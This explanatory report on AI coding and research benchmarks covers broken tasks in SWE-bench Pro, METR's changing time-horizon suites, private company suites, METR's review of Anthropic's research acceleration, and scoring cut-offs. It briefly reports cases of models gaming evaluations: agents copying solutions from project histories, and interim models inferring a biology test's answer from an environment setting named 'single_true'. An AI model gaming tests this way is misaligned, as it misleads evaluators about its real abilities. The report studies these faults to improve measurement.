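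OpenAI later audited Pro and reached a similar conclusion. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated those tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

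Strict tests and vague descriptions lower scores by making agents fail when they should pass, while lenient tests raise scores by accepting incomplete work. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. A reader can't correct a Pro score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because the effect depends on which broken tasks the model passed.

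Some agents also found the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Choosing projects by license does not prevent this kind of copying. To prevent it, Epoch AI deletes the later history from its Verified tasks.

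Scale has responded mostly by repairing the benchmark. It removed some outdated or unintended tests in February 2026, according to Scale AI's *SWE-bench_Pro-os*. Morph reports that Scale released Pro V2, a public set of 642 validated tasks, in September. That is only 89 fewer tasks than before, so if V2 is a cleaned-up version of the old set, Scale must have either fixed many of the tasks OpenAI called broken or disagreed that they were broken.

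Even on the original 731 tasks, scores from different dates can be hard to compare. OpenAI says the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score with at most 50 steps and $2 per task. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 has 41.8% with a limit of 250 steps and no cap on cost. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from looser limits.

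### From Verified to Pro

R&D World (2026) collected scores on both benchmarks from Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | Verified | Pro, public set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 points |

The four models rank in the same order on Verified and Pro, but neither subtracting a fixed number of points nor multiplying the failure rate by a fixed factor reliably converts a Verified score to a Pro score. Subtracting 15 points is about right for Fable 5 but puts Opus 4.8 more than four points too high. Fable 5 fails four times as often on Pro as on Verified, while Opus 4.8 fails 2.7 times as often.

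The pattern holds even less well across models from different companies. Morph lists developers' own scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, MiniMax M3, Qwen3.7 Max and Kimi K2.6. All five score between 80.2% and 80.6% on Verified, but they range from 54.2% to 60.6% on Pro. Gemini is tied for the highest score on Verified and has the lowest on Pro. Each company used its own scaffold, which could account for some of the spread.

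There is little reason to expect scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro to track each other closely. Verified consists of short Python fixes, many of which are probably in the models' training data. Pro's tasks involve far more code, in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and come with written requirements. Each benchmark also has its own faulty tasks, which different models may handle differently.

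Predicting a Verified score from a Pro score is no easier, because strong models now score close together at the top of Verified. Morph lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6% on Pro, more than 15 points below Fable 5. On Verified, Vals AI measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, slightly above the 95.0% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.

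## Time-horizon suites and their changing versions

A SWE-bench percentage is meaningful only for the set of tasks used to measure it. METR's time horizon instead expresses ability in human working time, so one scale can cover models as far apart as GPT-2 and GPT-5. The result still depends on the tasks. METR has changed its suite twice since March 2025, and some models' horizons moved by more than half with the first change.

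### How pass rates become a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and if a task gives partial credit, METR sets the score an agent must reach to pass.

METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's human completion time, *t*:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

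The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The log-odds are zero at a 50% chance of success, positive above it and negative below it. Each time the human time doubles, the log-odds fall by *b*, so a large *b* means the chance of success falls steeply as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2 to the power of *a*/*b*.

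A computer searches for the *a* and *b* that make the agent's passes and failures most probable. METR gives less weight to closely related tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes. Each task in a family of four counts half as much as a task unrelated to any other.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a *b* of 0.6 has about a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^1.2). The same agent's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, whose natural logarithm is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31, the number of times two hours must be halved to reach the 80% horizon.

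The table applies the same curve to five real tasks from the 2025 suite.

| Task | Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | 99.9% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 90% |
| Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 66% |
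| Make a tool for testing stock trades run about 30 times faster on a GPU | 8 hours | 23% |

These predictions assume that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty barely rises as human time increases from about 2 to 30 minutes.

In the original paper, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon was only about a tenth as long, so readers can't get an 80% horizon by dividing the 50% horizon by five. Both horizons come from the same curve, so they aren't separate measurements. METR points out that an agent that improves only on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

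METR fits each agent's curve separately, so testing a new model never changes an old model's horizon. If an old model's horizon changes, METR has changed the tasks, the human completion times or the fitting method, or has rerun the agent. It has done all of these since March 2025.

### The first suite, March 2025

The first suite had 170 tasks from three collections. METR wrote 66 questions that take a person between one and 30 seconds, which allowed it to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 tasks came mostly from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take between a minute and about 30 hours. The last seven were the RE-Bench environments, which take eight hours each. Only 14 tasks in the suite took eight hours or more, and half of them were from RE-Bench.

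On this suite, Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, using the developers' estimates of how long each fix would take, and found a shorter doubling time. METR later measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. A "time horizon" reported without its suite could therefore refer to very different kinds of tasks.

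### Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026

For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The new tasks all came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the first suite and included them once they passed its quality checks. It also revised 53 existing tasks and gave 26 of them a new human completion time. Most of the revisions and removals dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that an agent could easily pass by cheating.

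A later breakdown in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists 66 short questions, 157 HCAST tasks and five RE-Bench environments, so two of the 15 removed tasks must have come from RE-Bench. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done so well on RE-Bench. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

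The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR wanted more long tasks because the best models were passing most of its existing tasks. But it had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them on the first suite. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could not have used the tools without major changes to the scaffold. Other models had been far behind the best when they came out, so new estimates were unlikely to affect the trend.

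These are some of the models that METR measured on both versions:

| Model | First suite, minutes | Version 1.1, January 2026, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

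METR changed its evaluation harness at the same time, moving from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which AISI develops. It attributes most of the differences in the table to the tasks and to chance. Its tests on o3 support this. With Vivaria, o3's horizon was 94 minutes on the old tasks and 116 on the new ones. Switching to Inspect raised the horizon on the new tasks only to 119 minutes.

Time-horizon estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of this apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

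### The correction of March 2026

On March 3, 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The software had been applying regularization, a penalty that in this case favored small values of *b*. This made every curve a little too flat.

The effect on the 50% horizon depends on how strong the agent is. Suppose an agent passes 80% of two-hour tasks and METR has few tasks long enough to make it fail. The 50% horizon then depends heavily on how fast the curve falls beyond two hours. The curve reaches 50% at about 10 hours with a *b* of 0.6, and at nearly 14 hours with a *b* of 0.5. For weak agents, the error instead made the horizon too short, and for those in between it made little difference.

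According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov quotes a pre-correction estimate of 870 minutes (14.5 hours) for Opus 4.6. The corrected estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes is 17% lower. Both estimates belong to version 1.1, so readers can't tell from the version number alone which one a report used. The January figures in the table above also predate the correction.

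### Why version 1.1 stops working at 16 hours

To find where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. Version 1.1 soon ran short of tasks that the best agents failed. By early March 2026 the suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's Ajeya Cotra in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. The suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

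Shorter tasks can't make up for the missing ones. For two agents with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours, both with a *b* of 0.6, the formula predicts pass rates of 93% and 97% on one-hour tasks, which is a small gap to detect. On eight-hour tasks, the predicted rates are 69% and 85%. If all 31 of the suite's long tasks took exactly eight hours, one agent would pass about 21 of them and the other about 26, so a threefold difference in horizon would change the result by only about five tasks.

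The human times are another source of uncertainty, since METR estimated most of the long ones. In METR's analysis, about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take six.

Figures below the 16-hour limit can also be unreliable. Cotra did not take Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure literally, and its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

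### The November 2026 update

METR published its next suite on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

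*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week is longer than any task in version 1.1, so METR could not have measured such a horizon reliably before the update.

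The 40 hours and Opus 4.6's 12 hours come from different suites, so their ratio doesn't show that models had improved by a factor of 3.3 since February. The previous change of suite alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

The new doubling time also needs care. According to both news articles, horizons on METR's original chart doubled about every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the version 1.1 figure for models released since 2023. METR had in fact published several doubling times by January 2026:

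| Suite | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| First suite | Since 2019 | 6.4 months |
| First suite | Since 2023 | 5.4 months |
| First suite | Since 2024 | 3.6 months |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |

A doubling time of 3.6 months looks like an acceleration compared with 4.3 months and a slowdown compared with 2.9. It also matches the first suite's result for models since 2024. To tell whether progress has sped up, a reader needs trends that start in the same year and use the same tasks. Other choices affect the doubling time less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, though individual horizons changed much more.

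METR also tested work that depends on judgment, which a program can't easily grade. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it. This is hard to reconcile with Faisal's summary that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. METR and Faisal agree that models remain weaker on this work than on tasks with checkable answers.

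The weakness fits earlier results. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as novelty and changing conditions, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics problems, where software can check the answer. A horizon of a work week is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could take over a week of a researcher's job, which includes deciding what to study.

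### Checking a published horizon

Before comparing two horizons, a reader should check the suite version, success rate and date of each estimate. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, for example, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Five months later, the 50% figure on version 1.1 was 3 hours 34 minutes. Months after that, one of the explanations on METR's page of current results still used the old figure of 2 hours 17 minutes.

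A difference in success rate is the easiest to correct. If a report gives both the 50% and 80% horizons, they determine the whole curve. GPT-5's two launch figures give a *b* of about 0.56, which a reader can use to calculate the horizon at any other success rate, or the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks (26%).

Readers can sometimes avoid comparing scores from different versions of a suite. Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes on the first suite and wasn't among the 14 models in the January release, but it can be compared with GPT-5 on the first suite, where GPT-5's horizon was only 27% longer. Using GPT-5's 214 minutes on version 1.1 instead would make Grok 4's horizon look about half as long as GPT-5's. METR has published its data for the first suite and version 1.1, so readers can also recompute horizons for models that attempted the same tasks. If two models have no suite in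 common, one of them has to be tested again.

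## Companies' internal task suites

Much of developers' evidence about AI research ability now comes from private tasks, so outsiders can't rerun the tests.

### What the companies test

Some internal suites work like SWE-bench but use private code. The agent has to reproduce a change that an employee already made to the company's software. OpenAI's Monorepo-Bench worked this way.

Other tasks start from research that went wrong. The 41 bugs in OpenAI's Internal Research Debugging Evaluation took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra's score of 78.05% corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI thinks debugging may improve earlier than other research skills, because it takes a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. The suite also includes six tasks in which the agent has to rediscover misaligned behavior or a bad training environment, with no hint about what to look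 for.

Companies also test whether agents can speed up the training of a model. In OpenAI's NanoGPT task, the agent gets one H100 GPU and code that trains a small language model, and it has to reach a target level of quality in as little training time as possible. The score is the share of the original time it saves:

score = (original time − new time) / original time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it takes about 28% of the original time and is 3.6 times as fast. Anthropic reports results on a similar test as a multiple of the original speed. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

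Anthropic has also used broader research suites. Its late-2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists six tasks in the first suite: writing fast low-level programs, forecasting time series, training a language model, building a compiler, and solving two reinforcement learning problems, one with text and one with a four-legged robot.

The table covers the private suites in the two companies' cards from September 2026.

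| Suite | Tasks | What the score rewards | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Internal Research Debugging | 41 bugs | Finding and resolving the bugs | One for the High level, with no number in the text | GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, below the threshold |
| OpenAI, KernelGen 1P | No count in the text | Correct, fast programs for OpenAI's own hardware | None in the text | Shown in a chart; OpenAI calls it strong |
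| OpenAI, NanoGPT | One training setup | Share of training time saved | None in the text | Shown in a chart; GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic, CoBench | Slightly more than in August | Finding the causes of faults that engineers have diagnosed | 85%, by Anthropic's estimate | Mythos 5.1 scored below 85% |
| Anthropic, older research tasks | Several suites | Varies by task | Varies by task | Anthropic did not run them for Mythos 5.1 |

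OpenAI's section on self-improvement also includes its versions of two public benchmarks, MLE-bench and PostTrainBench. In November 2025, Google took its research score for Gemini 3 Pro from RE-Bench, which outsiders can run.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess the High level from those it ran for information, which helps readers see which scores counted toward the decision. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High level for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). GPT-6 Astra had fallen short on the debugging test less than three months earlier.

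### Following one company over time

An internal score is most useful for comparing a company's new model with its previous one, provided the suite hasn't changed. OpenAI used the same suite for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so readers can compare their scores.

The comparison doesn't reach further back, because OpenAI replaced its older self-improvement tests when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol. Models were nearing the maximum score on one of them, Monorepo-Bench. Another, OPQA, tested whether models could explain problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects, but OpenAI found that some of its questions had no solution under test conditions. The company also ran the older GPT-5.5 on the new suite, which keeps some continuity, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat it by 16 points. Readers still can't tell whether that is a bigger step than an earlier gain on Monorepo-Bench, because points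 may be much harder to earn on one suite than on the other.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. Anthropic still believed that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident of this than before.

Suites built from employees' pull requests may also come to measure something different as AI writes more of the code. Benzinga reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merges into its production software. A suite built from recent pull requests would partly test whether one model can reproduce another's work, and it would be hard to say how much human effort each task took.

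### Why these scores can't rank companies

Readers can't directly compare GPT-6 Astra's 78.05% on debugging with the 85% on CoBench that Anthropic associates with replacing its research staff, because each company took faults from its own systems and decided which ones to include. Readers can't tell which set is harder unless the same model takes both tests.

Converting the training-speed results to the same units doesn't make them comparable either, because the size of a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was. A 52-fold speed-up would score about 98% on OpenAI's NanoGPT scale, far above the best human solution, but an agent that starts with badly optimized code may reach a multiple that nobody could reach from a good starting point.

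### The arguments over secrecy

The best argument for private tasks is that they come from the work the company wants to evaluate. A company that wants to know whether a model could take over its research learns more by testing the model on tasks drawn from its own failed experiments than on a Kaggle competition. Many of these tasks would also be hard to publish without giving away trade secrets. KernelGen 1P, for example, requires OpenAI's own hardware and the reference material for programming it.

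Private tasks are also less likely to appear in training data. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which the agent is given a known browser flaw and must build an attack that exploits it. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI built an internal version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, which rules out that kind of recall.

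The main drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Engineers and forum users could count the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because the tasks were public. Nobody outside OpenAI could have found the unsolvable questions in OPQA, which made models look weaker than they were. A fault in a private biology test could have made models look stronger. Models had to predict which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some interim model versions worked out that the answer was one, because a setting in the test environment had a name containing "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the models' transcripts and has since retired the test.

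The developer also chooses the tasks, sets the threshold and decides when to retire a suite, and it has a commercial interest in the results. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic released its training-speed figures days after filing to go public. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and companies sometimes qualify their own numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

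One partial remedy is Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns 28 system cards from nine developers into trading cards so that readers can compare them and spot gaps in reporting. It can show that a threshold or task count is missing, but it can't supply the missing figure. Companies could also publish sample tasks, which would let readers judge the instructions and grading. Retired tasks are the easiest to release because contamination no longer matters for them. However, a company could pick flattering examples and might still have secrets to protect.

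An independent organization can hold the private tasks instead, as Scale AI does with the commercial set of SWE-bench Pro. This makes it possible to compare companies, but Scale's tasks come from startups' code, not from AI laboratories. An auditor needs access inside a laboratory to check that laboratory's own evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal research suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

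The later assessment went much further. METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on staffing and AI use. They also saw training metrics, the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

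Even before the redactions, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR mostly checked and interpreted Anthropic's measurements rather than repeating them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own capability index.

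| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

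Mowshowitz argues that the public models' scores alone fit a simpler explanation, in which progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased internal models don't fit that explanation, and outsiders can't reproduce those scores.

Access also let METR check Anthropic's public claims against its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

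The difference matters because the estimate is so close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the full assessment as a sign that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

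Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgments. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. The redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so readers have to take METR's word that it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration.

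METR kept some protections. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But publishing the missing material wouldn't settle the matter by itself. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together, so another expert with the same evidence might reach a different conclusion.

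Outside access doesn't always involve this much secrecy. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risk of misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. An assessment of how fast a company is improving its models is harder to publish, because the best evidence is also what competitors would most like to have.

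A UK House of Commons committee later asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

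## What counts as solving a task

Two parties can run the same tasks and publish different scores if they use different rules for counting a success. Some benchmarks require a complete solution, while others give partial credit. When evaluators convert partial credit into passes and fails, the cut-off they pick can affect the scores more than any difference between the agents.

### The rules of four benchmarks

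SWE-bench is all or nothing, so a patch that passes 49 of 50 hidden tests gets the same zero as an empty one.

MLE-bench places the agent's predictions on the original Kaggle competition's leaderboard, alongside the human entrants, and checks whether the agent would have won a medal. The headline score is the share of competitions in which the agent earns at least a bronze. Kaggle's medal cut-offs depend on how many teams entered.

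| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

An agent can win a bronze medal by placing 70th among 200 teams or 200th among 2,000, though the second result beats a much larger share of the field. A medal rate therefore depends partly on the sizes of the competitions in the subset. It also depends on which medals a report counts. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored MLE-bench runs by 27 models and found that 10.8% beat the gold cut-off.

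PaperBench gives partial credit through a rubric, which is a tree of requirements. OpenAI wrote each rubric with one of the original paper's authors (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *PaperBench*). The tree splits a broad goal, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions, into smaller and smaller ones. A language model marks only the smallest requirements, each as a pass or a fail. Every requirement has a weight for its importance, and the score for a larger goal is the weighted average of the scores below it.

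Suppose a rubric gives a paper's main experiment a weight of 3 and a follow-up experiment a weight of 1. An agent meets three of the four equally weighted requirements for the main experiment and none for the follow-up. Its score is (3 × 75% + 1 × 0%) / 4, or about 56%.

An agent can average 56% on PaperBench without fully replicating any of the papers. Some requirements cover whether the code looks correct, some whether it runs, and some whether the results match the paper's, so an agent can earn credit for code that never produces the right result. For OpenAI's o1, scores on the code-only variant, Code-Dev, had a correlation of 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark, so one score is a poor predictor of the other.

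RE-Bench puts each environment on a scale where the starting solution scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

In four of the seven environments, the "result" in this formula is a logarithm. For Fix Embedding, Kwa and colleagues give it as ln(loss − 1.5). The broken model's loss of 10.5 gives a starting result of ln(9.0), or 2.20, and the official solution's loss of 2.8 gives a reference result of ln(1.3), or 0.26. An agent that reduces the loss to 4.0 has a result of ln(2.5), or 0.92, so its score is (0.92 − 2.20) / (0.26 − 2.20), or 0.66.

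Without the logarithm, the same repair would score 0.84. With the logarithm, more of the score comes from the last reductions in loss, which are usually the hardest. An agent that reached a loss of 2.3 would score 1.25.

### Turning a continuous score into a pass

METR calculates its time horizons from passes and fails, so it converts RE-Bench scores by setting the pass mark in each environment at the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. Passing means matching a typical expert's day of work, which may be easier or harder than matching the reference solution. These people could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues note may have raised their scores. For HCAST tasks with partial credit, the pass mark is the score METR told the people it timed to aim for.

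The effect of a cut-off depends on how an agent's scores are spread out. In this invented example, two agents each make ten attempts at the same environment.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.55, 0.56, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pass rate with a cut-off of 0.4 | 100% | 50% |
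| Pass rate with a cut-off of 0.55 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass rate with a cut-off of 0.7 | 0% | 50% |
| Pass rate with a cut-off of 1.0 | 0% | 30% |

When the cut-off rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the steady agent's pass rate falls from 100% to zero, even though its work is the same, while the erratic agent's pass rate doesn't change. If one report gives an average score and another gives a pass rate, a reader can't convert between them without the scores of the individual attempts.

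An evaluator could avoid this problem through the choice of cut-off. *Zipbench* (2026), a method for shrinking large benchmarks, sets the cut-off so that the pass rate stays close to the average score. In the example, that would be 0.55. METR's pass marks have a clearer meaning in human terms, but they can produce a pass rate far from the average score.

METR also tried calculating time horizons directly from continuous scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was then nearly two hours, about twice as long as when runs were scored pass or fail. Kwa and colleagues thought this overstated the horizon, because on most tasks an agent can average a score of 0.5 more easily than it can match a person half the time.

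Even two pass rates from METR's own data can differ. In the 2025 paper, o3 passed 40% of its RE-Bench attempts, but it passed only 19% in the METR run logs collected by Stanford AIMS Lab. METR's early test of o3 covered five environments, and METR later revised tasks that agents could pass by cheating. Either difference could have lowered the rate.

A pass also hides how far an agent exceeded the cut-off. Dong and colleagues showed this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which the goal is to find the best solution possible. The contest scores separate the top ten models into three groups. When they re-scored the same runs as pass or fail against the median human contestant, all ten models tied. Raising the cut-off to the contest winner's score separated the newest models, but 89% of the older ones then scored zero on every task.

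They found even larger differences when they re-ran some tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and recorded the measurements that its tests normally discard. On a task about optimizing an investment portfolio, every run by Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed. Opus 5's median program was 10.9 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.3 times for the other two models.

Continuous scores don't always separate models better. On MLE-bench, Dong and colleagues could distinguish more groups among the top ten models with medals than with a continuous score, because a few extreme results on Kaggle's metrics outweighed the rest. Continuous scores help most when nearly all of the strong models already pass.

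### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

SWE-bench's tests check what the code does. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept AI patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects: two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by agents built on five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the tests. For each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason for doing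 so.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without knowing which patches came from people. Their projects had already accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study. METR treated this as a measure of how strict and inconsistent the reviews were, and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

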